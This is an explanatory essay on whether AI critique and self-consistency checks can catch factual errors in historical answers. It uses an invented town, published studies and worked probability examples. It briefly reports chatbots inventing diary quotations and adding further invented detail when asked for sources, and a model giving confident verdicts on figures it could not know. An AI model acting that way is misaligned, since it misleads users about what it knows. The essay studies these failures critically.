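# Can model critique verify open-ended factual answers? History and the errors a language model repeats

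## The problem, shown on the history of a town

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer factual questions in fluent prose whether or not they have the facts right. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a *hallucination*. One proposed remedy is critique, in which a model checks an answer, its own or another model's, for errors. Critique is inexpensive and needs no expert. When the answer is computer code, anyone can also run the program to see whether it works. Historical claims can't be tested that way, and there is a fairly simple argument that critique must therefore fail on them.

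An invented example will help to lay the argument out. The town does not exist and no real model wrote these answers. Suppose that a user asks a model ten times, in the same words, for a short history of a small town. Each of the ten answers is a *sample*. Someone who took the samples to the town's archive would find this:

- The founding year. All ten samples give 1834. The town's charter says 1843.
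- The founder. Each sample names a different man.
- The population in 1900. The model gives 2,400 in one paragraph and 3,100 a few paragraphs later.
- The mill fire. All ten samples say that the mill burned in 1871, and it did.
- The railway. All ten samples say, in one wording or another, that the railway made the town prosper.

A reader who has the samples but not the archive can still see that the founder's name is a guess and that at least one of the population figures is wrong. But the founding year and the mill fire both appear in every sample with no sign of doubt, so the reader can't tell from the samples that one of them is false.

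### Errors that people with local knowledge have caught

Real models make mistakes of these kinds, and the people who catch them have usually known the answer beforehand. *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) gives a clear example. Sand teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University and uses in class a diary entry about the 1944 Battle of Saipan by Setsuko S., a 16-year-old schoolgirl who spent the battle in the Japanese countryside and never went to Saipan. He translated the entry himself from an edition that her family printed privately in 2019, and it is not online.

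Sand asked three chatbots what she had said about Saipan in her diary. Google's Gemini Pro said she was a typist for a company on the island, and quoted a line from an unidentified Japanese soldier's diary as the opening of hers. ChatGPT made up several lines of direct quotation. When Sand asked for sources, both chatbots added detail to what they had made up. DeepSeek correctly answered that it knew of no public record of such a diary.

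Gemini Pro and ChatGPT come from different companies, yet both put the girl in the battle. Sand plausibly suggests that this is because nearly everything in English that connects Japan with Saipan is about the battle, so a question containing a Japanese name, a diary and the island makes an answer about the battle more likely. He is rightly wary of generalising from one quick test, since three chatbots and one question cannot show how often models share a mistake. The test does show that models can share a mistake, though they don't always.

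In *Some alternative histories of Almonte, courtesy of artifical intellegence*, Eades asked several online writing services for the history of Almonte, a real town in Ontario, and got four incompatible beginnings: a military post of about 1783, a land grant of 1784, a military outpost of 1792, and a refuge for Irish immigrants fleeing the famine of 1847. The services traced the town's name variously to an Iroquois word, a Spanish word and an almond tree. Eades reports that none of it was even close. These errors resemble the invented founder, and a reader who knew nothing about Almonte could have seen from the contradictions that something was wrong. However, the test dates from the GPT-3 era and compared different services, so it is weak evidence of how much one current model varies from sample to sample.

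Some wrong numbers can be caught by checking a single record. In Philomath News' *A conversation about Philomath with ChatGPT*, the chatbot gave the Oregon town's population as 4,700, but the 2020 census had counted 5,350. Other errors are harder to catch without understanding the record itself. Lubar (2026), in *AI for Local History Organizations*, gave an AI tool the 1910 census data for Little Compton, Rhode Island, and it found 210 people whom the census linked to the Azores. The correct number was 298. The tool had missed that the census takers used five different names for the islands. Lubar, a historian, had noticed this after weeks with the data, and one of his recommendations to local history societies is "Know more than the AI."

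The railway claim also resembles an error that Clayton, who has published a book on Yellowstone, describes in *Why AI Can't Write History*. He reviewed a machine-written history of Yellowstone in which one passage implied that Harry Yount, whom many credit as the first park ranger in the United States, led to the founding of the National Park Service in 1916. The facts about Yount and the founding were true, and Clayton grants that Yount influenced how later rangers thought about their work, but the passage gave no support for a causal link.

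In *Artificial history*, Buntin criticizes ChatGPT's brief account of Cassville, Missouri, mostly for what it left out. The answer described the town as a Union stronghold in the Civil War but did not mention that it was also the temporary seat of Missouri's Confederate government in 1861. It also left out the 1893 fire that destroyed most of the business district. Much of the rest could have described any small town. A critic looking for false statements would have found little to flag in this account. Omissions can mislead just as badly as false statements, but they are not hallucinations in the sense used here.

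### Where samples come from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Because of the random draw, the same request made ten times can produce ten different histories of the town.

The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model on an enormous quantity of text until it predicts well what comes next. Suppose that an old county directory misprinted the town's founding year as 1834 and that dozens of web pages copied the error. A model trained on those pages might give 1834 a probability of 99%. The chance that ten samples all contain 1834 is then 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. Suppose also that no page in the training text included the founder's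 name. The model still has to produce a name, so the probability spreads over surnames that would suit the period. If it spreads evenly over fifty of them, two samples will contain the same surname only one time in fifty.

Neither calculation uses the charter. The 99% reflects how the training text shaped the model, and it would be the same if the directory had been right. It is convenient to say that the model "believes" the answer is 1834, meaning only that it reliably gives that answer.

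### What a critic does, and what a test does

The *generator* is the model that writes the answer, and a *critic* is a model that looks for errors in it. The critic may be the generator given a new instruction ("list the factual mistakes in this text"), a copy of the generator that developers have trained further for the job, or a model from another company. Its verdict is also model-written text, so it can be wrong in all the ways that the history can.

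The critic is therefore worth separating from whatever determines whether a claim is correct. *RLAC* (2025), which describes a method of training models to write free-form text, does this explicitly. The critic proposes one specific point on which the generator's answer is likely to fail, and an external validator checks that point. The critic earns a reward when the validator confirms the failure, and the generator earns one when the critic cannot find a failure that the validator confirms. A critic of the town history might well pick out the founding year to check, but the correct year, 1843, would still have to come from another source.

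Code is easy to check without relying on what any model believes. A programmer can test a sorting function in a fraction of a second by running it on a few lists whose correct order is already known. A program can still pass every test and fail on a case that nobody thought to include. Formal proof is stricter. A proof checker goes through each step of a proof written in a formal language, and if it accepts them all, the theorem as stated follows from the axioms.

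History is a *hard-to-verify domain*, meaning a field with no cheap and reliable mechanical test of an answer. *Features as Rewards*, a research page from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, uses almost this example. According to the page, checking a claim about a historical figure's life takes either a person who knows the field or a model that can search the web, and both are too slow and too expensive to consult at every step of training. Goodfire calls such work "open-ended tasks", meaning tasks for which precise checking is too expensive or not feasible. In the town's history, the founding year is expensive to check because somebody has to find the charter, while it may not be feasible to check what made the town prosper, even with every surviving document available.

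American Ancestors' *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogical Research* gives an idea of the work needed to check a claim that a chatbot can write in moments. In the summer of 2025, a patron asked ChatGPT for the marriage record of a couple in late eighteenth-century Boston. The chatbot gave a date and three sensible places to look for the record. Genealogists at American Ancestors searched their own databases and the FamilySearch site but could not find it. A failed search is also weaker evidence than a failed test, because a marriage can take place and leave no record that anyone can find.

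### The argument against critique in history

Short of a test, a reader has to rely on evidence that bears on a claim without settling it. A *verification signal* is any observation that is more likely when a claim is true than when it is false, or the reverse. Its strength is the ratio of those two probabilities, and by Bayes' rule the odds that the claim is true after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by that ratio:

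odds after = odds before × P(observation if true) / P(observation if false)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ten samples agree on 90% of the true claims in a collection and on 30% of the false ones. Agreement is then three times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, so it raises even odds that a claim is true to three to one. If the two percentages were equal, agreement would not help distinguish true claims from false ones. Agreement can also be useful on average but misleading in a particular case, such as the year 1834, which would be among the 30% of false claims that the samples agree on.

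The argument that critique cannot check history denies that any useful signal is available. It has four premises.

1. Agreement between samples measures the generator's confidence, not truth.
2. A critic built from the same model judges by the same beliefs.
3. Other models share many of those beliefs.
4. No other affordable signal exists.

Therefore critique cannot handle history.

The claim that critique "cannot" verify an answer needs strong premises. The ratio would have to be close to one, or at least too close to one to be useful, for every signal a critic could feasibly obtain. Showing that agreement sometimes misleads, or that two models sometimes make the same mistake, is not enough. The premises also apply to different parts of the town's history, so one of them could hold for the founding year and not matter for the population.

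The first premise applies mainly to the founding year and the mill fire. Ten samples agree on each, but under the premise this agreement reflects only the model's probabilities. The founder's name is already doubtful because the samples disagree about it. The premise also applies to the railway claim, because a stock phrase about railways and prosperity may appear in every sample whatever happened in this town.

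If the same model then acts as critic, the second premise predicts that it will accept "founded in 1834" because the date matches what it would have written. It should accept the mill fire for the same reason, this time correctly. A critic needs no knowledge of the town to notice that 2,400 and 3,100 cannot both be the population in the same year, so the premise does not affect whether it catches the contradiction. The premise does apply to judging which figure is right, if either is. The critic may have no stable belief about the founder to judge by.

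The third premise is meant to rule out turning to a model from another company. If dozens of web pages copied the misprint, the second model probably learned from many of the same pages and will also favour 1834. The railway claim has the same problem, since both models will have learned from many town histories in which the railway brings prosperity. The premise applies less to the founder's name. If the second model never saw the name either, it will most likely give a different one, which confirms that the first was a guess but leaves the right name unknown.

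The fourth premise covers all five claims, and the rest of the argument depends on it. A charter would settle the founding year and might name the founder, a census return would settle the population, and an old newspaper would confirm the fire. The premise is that consulting such documents costs too much, even where they exist. Figures from Goodfire suggest why someone might think so. The company spent roughly $2,500 on a training run of about 360 steps, and estimates that the same money would have paid for only three to five steps if a model with web search had judged the claims. These figures support the premise, but Goodfire had an interest in the comparison, because it was making the case for a cheaper signal of its own, read from the model's internal activations. The figures also apply to training, where a system has to judge very large numbers of claims. One person checking one town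 history would pay much less.

Retrieval, an automatic search for documents to use as evidence, would weaken the premise only if the documents were sound. Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *How Much Can You Trust AI?* describes a search for the history of caber tossing in Arkansas, in which Google's AI Overview presented material from the encyclopedia's own April Fools' entry as fact. Even sound documents would not settle the railway claim. A ledger can show that freight and population rose after the line opened, but historians could still disagree about whether the railway was the reason.

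## What agreement between samples measures

*Self-consistency* is agreement among several samples from the same model, all answering the same question, used as a sign of correctness. Checking for it requires no documents and no second model. The first premise of the argument is that this agreement measures only the generator's confidence. The example of the invented town, where ten samples agreed on a false founding year, fits the premise, but one invented case can't show how often real models agree on false answers or how useful the check is for other claims.

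### Two ways to measure agreement

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, described a method that checks a long answer one sentence at a time:

1. The model writes one answer with the randomness turned off, so that it gives roughly its most probable text.
2. The model answers the same request another 20 times with the randomness on.
3. A language model compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the 20 samples, and answers yes or no to whether the sample supports the sentence.
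4. A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1. The average over the samples is the sentence's score, and a high score marks a likely hallucination.

For the town, a sentence giving the founding year as 1834 would score 0 because every sample supports it, while a sentence naming the founder would score close to 1. Manakul and colleagues also tried four other ways of comparing the texts. The best of these uses a small classifier to judge whether one text contradicts another, and takes less compute to run.

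*Semantic entropy* is a measure of how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended it to longer texts. It deals with the problem that a model can phrase one answer in many ways, so that "founded in 1834" and "dates back to 1834" should count as the same answer. There are three steps:

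1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The sum runs over the groups, and p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c. If the software provides the probability of each sampled answer, p(c) is the sum of those probabilities within the group, rescaled so that the values for all groups add up to one. Otherwise, p(c) is the share of samples in the group. With natural logarithms, the result is measured in nats.

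In the invented town, each of the ten samples named a different founder. Every group then has a share of one tenth, and the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, which is the most that ten samples can give. Suppose instead that the samples contained only three names, which came up 4, 3 and 3 times:

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09 nats

All ten samples gave the year 1834, so they form a single group with a share of 1. Because ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. The mill fire of 1871, which really happened, also has an entropy of 0.

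The grouping step can fail on dates, which history questions often ask for. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked when a television service launched sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were correct, but the grouping treated them as different answers, so the entropy was high.

Samples of a whole town history are harder to compare, because one may describe the railway and another the church without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split a long text into *atomic claims*, single statements that a reader can check separately. A model writes questions that each claim would answer, such as "When was the town founded?", and the generator answers each question three more times. The claim's score is the average entropy over its questions.

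### How well agreement catches scattered errors

An *inconsistent error* is a wrong answer that changes from sample to sample, like the founder's name. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model. The model was asked for the same date three times and told to answer only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates. Three different answers in three samples have an entropy of ln 3, about 1.10 nats, so a reader who didn't know the right date would still have had a clear sign that the model was unreliable here.

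Manakul and colleagues tested their method, SelfCheckGPT, on 238 short encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found something false in 73% of them. The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking of the sentences would score 73.0 and a perfect one 100. The yes-or-no version of SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4.

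They also replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, to see how much a reliable document would add. On the main test it added almost nothing (93.6). In a harder test, which left out passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely, the task was to find wholly false sentences among the rest. A random ranking would score 29.7, while the samples scored 53.2 and the Wikipedia paragraph 65.3. The document was clearly better than the samples on this harder test, which is closer to the town history's mix of true and false statements.

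The usual score for semantic entropy is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 to 0.70 for three other methods.

Jacomy and Borra (2024) ran the test closest to history in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*. They asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia articles. Instead of sampling at random, they set the randomness to its minimum and worded the request in 32 slightly different ways. GPT-4, as of July 2023, gave the right date 54.4% of the time, but 90.8% of the time when all 32 wordings produced the same date. Answers about famous people were more consistent. If the same is true of places, many errors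 about an obscure town should differ from one answer to the next, and the check works best on errors of that kind.

But it doesn't work for every model. Falcon-7B, a much smaller model, gave the same date under all 32 wordings for 20 of the people, and only one of those dates was right. In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) also got poor results with Mistral-7B on seven question sets, with an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for checks modelled on SelfCheckGPT. These two figures deserve less weight than the others because some correct answers were probably counted as errors. Bera and colleagues marked an answer wrong whenever its wording was too far from the reference answer on an automatic similarity measure.

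Most of these models are several generations old, so the exact numbers may not hold for current ones. Still, the results are good enough to show that agreement between samples carries some information about truth.

### Why more samples stop helping

If ten samples are useful, a thousand might seem much better. Let p stand for the model's probabilities over all the answers it could give to one question. Every sample is a draw from p. Once p is fixed, the town's charter has no further influence on what the samples contain, so

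P(samples | p, claim true) = P(samples | p, claim false)

The ratio of these two probabilities is one, so by Bayes' rule someone who already knew p exactly would learn nothing about the founding year from any number of samples. Samples are informative only because readers don't know p, and because p tends to be more concentrated when the model's most probable answer is right.

Going from a few samples to ten helps somewhat. If the model gives a wrong answer with probability 70%, three samples will all contain it about 34% of the time, and ten samples only about 3%. But the gains run out. In tests by Manakul and colleagues, the correlation between the method's scores and human scores for whole passages rose only from 0.76 with four samples to 0.78 with twenty. They also point out that a simple language model built from the samples alone would converge on the model that generated them, given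 enough samples.

In the earlier example the model gave 1834 a probability of 99%, so a thousand samples would contain about ten with some other year. If it were always the same other year, the entropy would settle at about 0.06 nats. The reader would then have a very good estimate of the model's probabilities but still wouldn't know the year in the charter. Repeating the question can't change p, but rewording it can, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) treats rewording as a separate kind of consistency check.

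### A thousand claims

To see what the check can and can't do, suppose a model makes 1,000 historical claims and a reader flags every claim on which the samples disagree.

| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Samples scatter | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

The filter flags 210 of the 280 errors, or 75%, but also 90 of the 720 true claims. Of the 700 claims that pass, 10% are false, compared with 28% before filtering. Samples agree on 87.5% of the true claims and 25% of the false ones, so agreement is a useful signal that multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 3.5.

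Most of the 70 errors that pass would pass again if the 700 claims were resampled, because the model would tend to produce the same answers. Yet the reader now has more reason to trust these errors than before the check. The one-in-ten error rate is invented, but it is close to the rate Jacomy and Borra found when GPT-4 gave the same birth date under every wording.

The first premise is therefore correct about what agreement measures, and it shows that this check can't catch some errors. It doesn't show that critique fails, because a model's confidence correlates with the truth well enough for agreement to be informative. The important question is how many errors the check can't catch.

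### Errors that a model repeats

A *self-consistent error* is a wrong answer that the model gives repeatedly across samples, like the year 1834. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) argues that the model spreads misinformation when it makes such errors, whereas it hides its uncertainty when its errors vary across samples. It also argues that measuring uncertainty can't deal with self-consistent errors, which may require cleaner training data or a check against outside sources.

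In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) defined these errors precisely enough to count them. They took the model's answer with the randomness off, then drew 15 more with it on. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error if any of them differed.

This test is less strict than it looks, because the count depends on the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the draws are. At a temperature of 1, the software draws from the model's unaltered probabilities. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, which in effect squares the probabilities and rescales them, and so favours the leading answer. Suppose an answer depends on a single token, and the leading token has a probability of 90% and one alternative has 10%. All 15 samples would give the leading answer about 21% of the time at a temperature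 of 1, and about 83% of the time at 0.5. For some of the errors in this count, the answers would therefore vary between samples in a check such as SelfCheckGPT, which samples at a temperature of 1.

Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, using science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. The largest model had about seventy times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

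One plausible explanation is that a larger model retains more of its training text, so it guesses less often, but it also retains the text's mistakes. Tan and colleagues didn't test this. They mention misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes, without settling the question.

If the trend holds, agreement becomes a less useful check as models improve. Suppose that, in the invented example, a larger model consistently gives the right answer to 160 of the 210 questions that had produced scattered errors, but still repeats the other 70 errors. It makes 120 errors instead of 280, but the filter catches only 50 of them, or 42%, down from 75%. Farquhar and colleagues took the success of semantic entropy as a sign that arbitrary errors were a principal category of error, and this was probably true of the models they tested. It may be less true of larger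 ones, though the models Tan and colleagues tested are small by current standards.

They then tested four types of detector on each kind of error. The first averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The second asks the model whether its answer is true and takes the probability of a "true" verdict. The third is semantic entropy with ten samples. The fourth is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the likely truth of a claim, from the model's internal activations. These are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The table gives the range of AUROC scores over four models and both question sets, and includes a version of the probe that adds a second model.

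| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
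| The same, with a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

On the errors Tan and colleagues selected, semantic entropy falls from the best of the methods that need no training to the worst. This follows almost directly from how they defined the errors. They selected wrong answers on which the samples agreed, so the entropy is close to zero and a wrong answer can at best tie with a right one. If a fifth of the right answers show some spread and the rest show none, the expected AUROC is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The low scores confirm that the check fails on these errors, but they can't show how common the errors are.

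The other rows are more informative, because the definition doesn't guarantee that those detectors do badly. All of them did worse on self-consistent errors, and token probabilities were sometimes no better than chance. But the probes kept much of their accuracy, so the activations must contain some information about truth that the sampled answers don't.

### Adding a probe on a second model

Tan and colleagues had noticed that models often repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. They therefore gave a second model the question together with the first model's answer, recorded the second model's activations at the last token, and trained a separate probe on them. The combined score is a weighted average:

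score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (second model's probe)

The weight λ is the value that worked best on separate validation questions. The second model only has to process the answer once, so this method takes less compute than comparing sampled answers from two models.

Adding the second probe raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.05 to 0.10 when the probes were trained on the other question set, and by 0.01 to 0.08 when they were trained on the same one. On SciQ answers from Qwen2.5-7B, adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the score from 0.825, for Qwen's own probe, to 0.845, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best value of λ was 1, so the first model's activations added nothing.

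This is good evidence that some errors agreement can't catch are still detectable, but weaker evidence that errors about a small town are. The probes learn from answers already marked right or wrong, and both question sets consist of facts with known answers. If neither model encountered the town's charter in training, the second model's activations probably contain nothing that would identify 1834 as false.

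### Errors that follow from earlier errors

So far we have considered each claim separately, but in a long answer the model generates each new sentence from text that already contains its earlier mistakes. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied how these errors build up. Models from three families wrote long factual answers, and for most of the tests a Claude model with web search labelled each claim as supported or unsupported.

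Chakrabarti's main result is that larger models make fewer unsupported claims at the start of an answer but get worse faster as it continues. On one set of prompts, 63% of the smallest Qwen3 model's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer, compared with 11% of the largest model's. By the end, the rate had risen by 14% of its initial value for the smallest model and by 153% for the largest. The largest model's relative rise is so large partly because its starting rate was so low. Its final rate was about 28%, less than half the smallest model's starting rate, so the abstract's conclusion that "Bigger language models are less reliable" is misleading.

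The finding that errors follow one another is better supported. For example, a model that has invented a founder for the town is likely to invent his career too. In answers from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the claim after an unsupported one was also unsupported 50% of the time, compared with 29% after a supported one.

Chakrabarti argues that detectors which use only the model's own output distribution should miss many of these later errors. Write p_M for the probability that the model gives to a possible next token, p_O for the probability that a larger reference model gives to it, and δ for ln p_M − ln p_O. Averaged over tokens drawn from the model,

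E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ)

The first term is the square of the average disagreement between the two models. The second, which Chakrabarti calls risk, is how much the disagreement varies across possible tokens. Nobody can compute the risk from p_M alone, and both semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT rely on samples from p_M.

The formula doesn't prove that such detectors fail, because a quantity computed from p_M could still track the risk. The model's uncertainty and the risk do both jump at the first unsupported claim, but the uncertainty then falls halfway back in less than one token, while the risk takes roughly three to five. The reference model is also a model, so disagreement with it is not the same as error.

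Chakrabarti tested the prediction by computing semantic entropy for unsupported claims from four Qwen3 models. Of these claims, 2,858 came first in a run of errors and 10,900 directly followed another unsupported claim. Average entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims. In the largest model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats.

That is a weaker warning on the more common kind of error, but the paper's word for it, "blind", is too strong. The comparison leaves out supported claims, so it can't show how many of the later errors a reader would miss. Chakrabarti doesn't claim to have compared detectors directly, and no human has checked the Claude model's labels.

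The scoring may also account for part of the drop. Chakrabarti sorted 25 samples for each claim by whether they supported it, contradicted it or did neither. Suppose the model invents a founder and adds that he was a miller in Vermont. The other samples name different founders and don't mention the miller, so all 25 could fall under "neither" and give an entropy of zero. SelfCheckGPT would give the same sentence a score of 1, since no sample supports it.

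Asking a separate question about each atomic claim would avoid that problem but could introduce another. A question about what the founder did before he came to the town has to identify the founder. If it uses the invented name, every new sample starts from the same false premise, and the samples may well agree.

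## What a critic built from the same model can catch

The argument's second premise is that a critic built from the same model judges by the same beliefs. Whether such a critic can find the generator's mistakes depends largely on what caused them.

### Slips, guesses and false beliefs

A *slip* is an error that a model makes although it has learned the right fact. Suppose the 1900 census counted 3,100 people in the invented town, and the model gives this figure 90% of the time and 2,400 the other 10%. If one paragraph of the history contains 2,400, a critic that works out the population from scratch will probably get 3,100, detect the mismatch and propose the right correction.

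A *guess* is an answer that the model makes up because it hasn't learned the correct one. The founder's name is a guess. The critic may catch it, because if it answers the question again it will probably give a different name, just as a second sample would.

A *false belief* is a false claim that the model has learned as fact. The founding year of 1834 is an example, and the critic will tend to accept it. Telling the critic to be stricter doesn't help much, because it has no better grounds for rejecting this year than for rejecting the year of the mill fire, which is correct.

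The two population figures could come from a slip or from two guesses, and the critic can reliably resolve the contradiction only if the model has learned the correct figure. There is also no sharp boundary between the categories. A model might answer 1834 in 60% of its attempts and 1843 in the other 40%, and nobody could detect that split from one answer.

The tests by Tan and colleagues suggest that the premise is too strong. If it were strictly true, a model would never reject an answer that it gives every time. But when models judged their own answers, their verdicts were somewhat better than chance even on errors that they repeated in every sample. So a model's judgement of an answer can differ from its tendency to give it.

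### Checking a sum and recognising a fact

The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes the gap in computation from the gap in factual recall, and distinguishes both from matters of taste, which nobody can score objectively.

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and finding an answer can take more computation than checking it. With 1, 1, 4 and 6, a player may need several attempts to find 1 × 1 × 4 × 6, but anyone can check this answer by multiplying. A few checks on a town history also require only what is on the page. If the text says that the town was founded in 1834 and celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 1893, the reader can subtract the dates to see that something is wrong.

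With only "founded in 1834" to go on, though, a critic has nothing to calculate and must have learned something about the year. Judging the year may still be easier than recalling it, much as people recognise names they could not have recalled. To write the right year, the model has to rank it above every other year, but to give a verdict it only has to choose between "true" and "false". The difficulty also depends on which wrong answer the critic is shown. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

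They score a critic by its weighted accuracy, where α is the share of claims that are false:

accuracy = (1 − α) × P(accept if true) + α × P(reject if false)

They then subtract the larger of α and 1 − α, the accuracy of a critic that always gives the more common verdict. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 28% were false, so a critic that accepted everything would be right 72% of the time. A critic therefore needs accuracy above 72% to get a positive score. This standard is demanding, because a critic that falls short can still shift the odds that a particular claim is true.

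### How training opens the gap

To control what the models had learned, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a drug called Hoibalbali that cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight open models on them, a smaller one (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. After each pass through the sentences, they asked each model for the answer and had it judge a right answer and a wrong one. The training text contained none of these questions.

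In the first phase, as the models learned the facts, all eight learned to judge answers before they could produce them. At some points a model judged answers much better than chance but almost never produced the right one itself. This gap between judging and producing usually closed with more training, although in the smallest Phi-4 model it lasted throughout. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

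In the second phase, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented answers, but their verdicts got worse more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy, especially in the larger models. This is the best case for a critic built from the same model. A model that learned the town's charter date early in training might no longer produce 1843 but still recognise it or reject 1834.

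In the third phase, the researchers updated the fact by changing the answer in all ten sentences and training only on the new versions. The models then gave the new answer, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and attribute it to training text that stated the new fact without denying the old one. Real corrections often don't deny the old fact either. If later training included the charter, the generator might write 1843 while the critic would accept either year, which would make the critic less reliable than the generator.

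The training sentences were short, stated each fact explicitly, and were given to models that had already been trained. Ordinary web text is messier, so the size and timing of the gap may differ in practice.

### Verdicts from commercial models

Davidson and colleagues then tested the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on real records from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. They asked each model for a figure, then asked it to judge the true figure and an altered one. The table averages the results over the three kinds of record, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

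| Model | Gives the right figure | Accepts the true figure | Rejects the altered figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

The models' results varied with how widely an event was covered. For old or thinly covered events, they could neither recall the figure nor judge whether a proposed one was right. With somewhat more coverage they could judge a figure but not recall it, and for recent, widely reported events they could do both. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. If two people proposed different scores and one was right, the model would accept only the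 right one in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88, treating the two verdicts as independent), only the wrong one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest. These rates may not hold for a small town's founding year, which is probably less well covered than professional basketball.

More reasoning didn't improve recall. Raising GPT 5.4 from low to medium reasoning effort made it accept more true figures (90%) but reject slightly fewer altered ones (61%). This isn't surprising for lottery numbers, because past draws can't be worked out by reasoning.

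The models also gave verdicts on figures they had no basis for judging. None declined to give one, although several declined to supply figures they didn't know. In one lottery case, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that statements in prompts of this kind usually match the records, so the statement was probably right. In another, it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably made up as a test. Neither argument depended on which numbers had won, so these verdicts were guesses too.

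Near misses were harder to reject than random errors. Davidson and colleagues asked which song held a given position in the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. Models were less likely to reject a song that had held that position the week before or after than they were to reject another song picked at random from the top ten. Similarly, a critic might well accept the town's 1890 population as the figure for 1900.

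A more basic difficulty in applying these results to self-critique is that the researchers supplied the wrong answers, and an altered basketball score is usually not the score the model would have given. When a model checks its own work, the wrong answers are the ones it finds most probable. *Mind the Gap* (2024) came closer to this by having models filter their own answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, filtering barely improved accuracy, even for models that answered only 23% to 46% of the questions correctly.

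Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gap closed because the models in that test had learned the facts so well. There were too many wrong answers for this to be the whole explanation, although a mixture of well-learned and completely unknown facts would also produce little gap. The origin of the wrong answers is at least as plausible an explanation, and it would mean that a model can often catch factual mistakes from other sources while accepting its own.

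### Cross-examination

A critic can check a claim indirectly by asking the model separate questions and comparing the answers with the text. Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced an early version, Chain-of-Verification, in 2023. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among attempts to reduce hallucination. The model writes a draft, then writes questions that would check it. The model answers these questions, ideally without the draft in view so that the draft's mistakes don't influence the answers. It then revises the draft where the answers conflict with it.

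Asking a separate question about each fact is a good way to catch slips. If the draft mistakenly contains 2,400, the question "What was the town's population in 1900?" gives the model another chance to produce the correct figure, 3,100. But the question "When was the town founded?" will produce the same wrong date, 1834, again.

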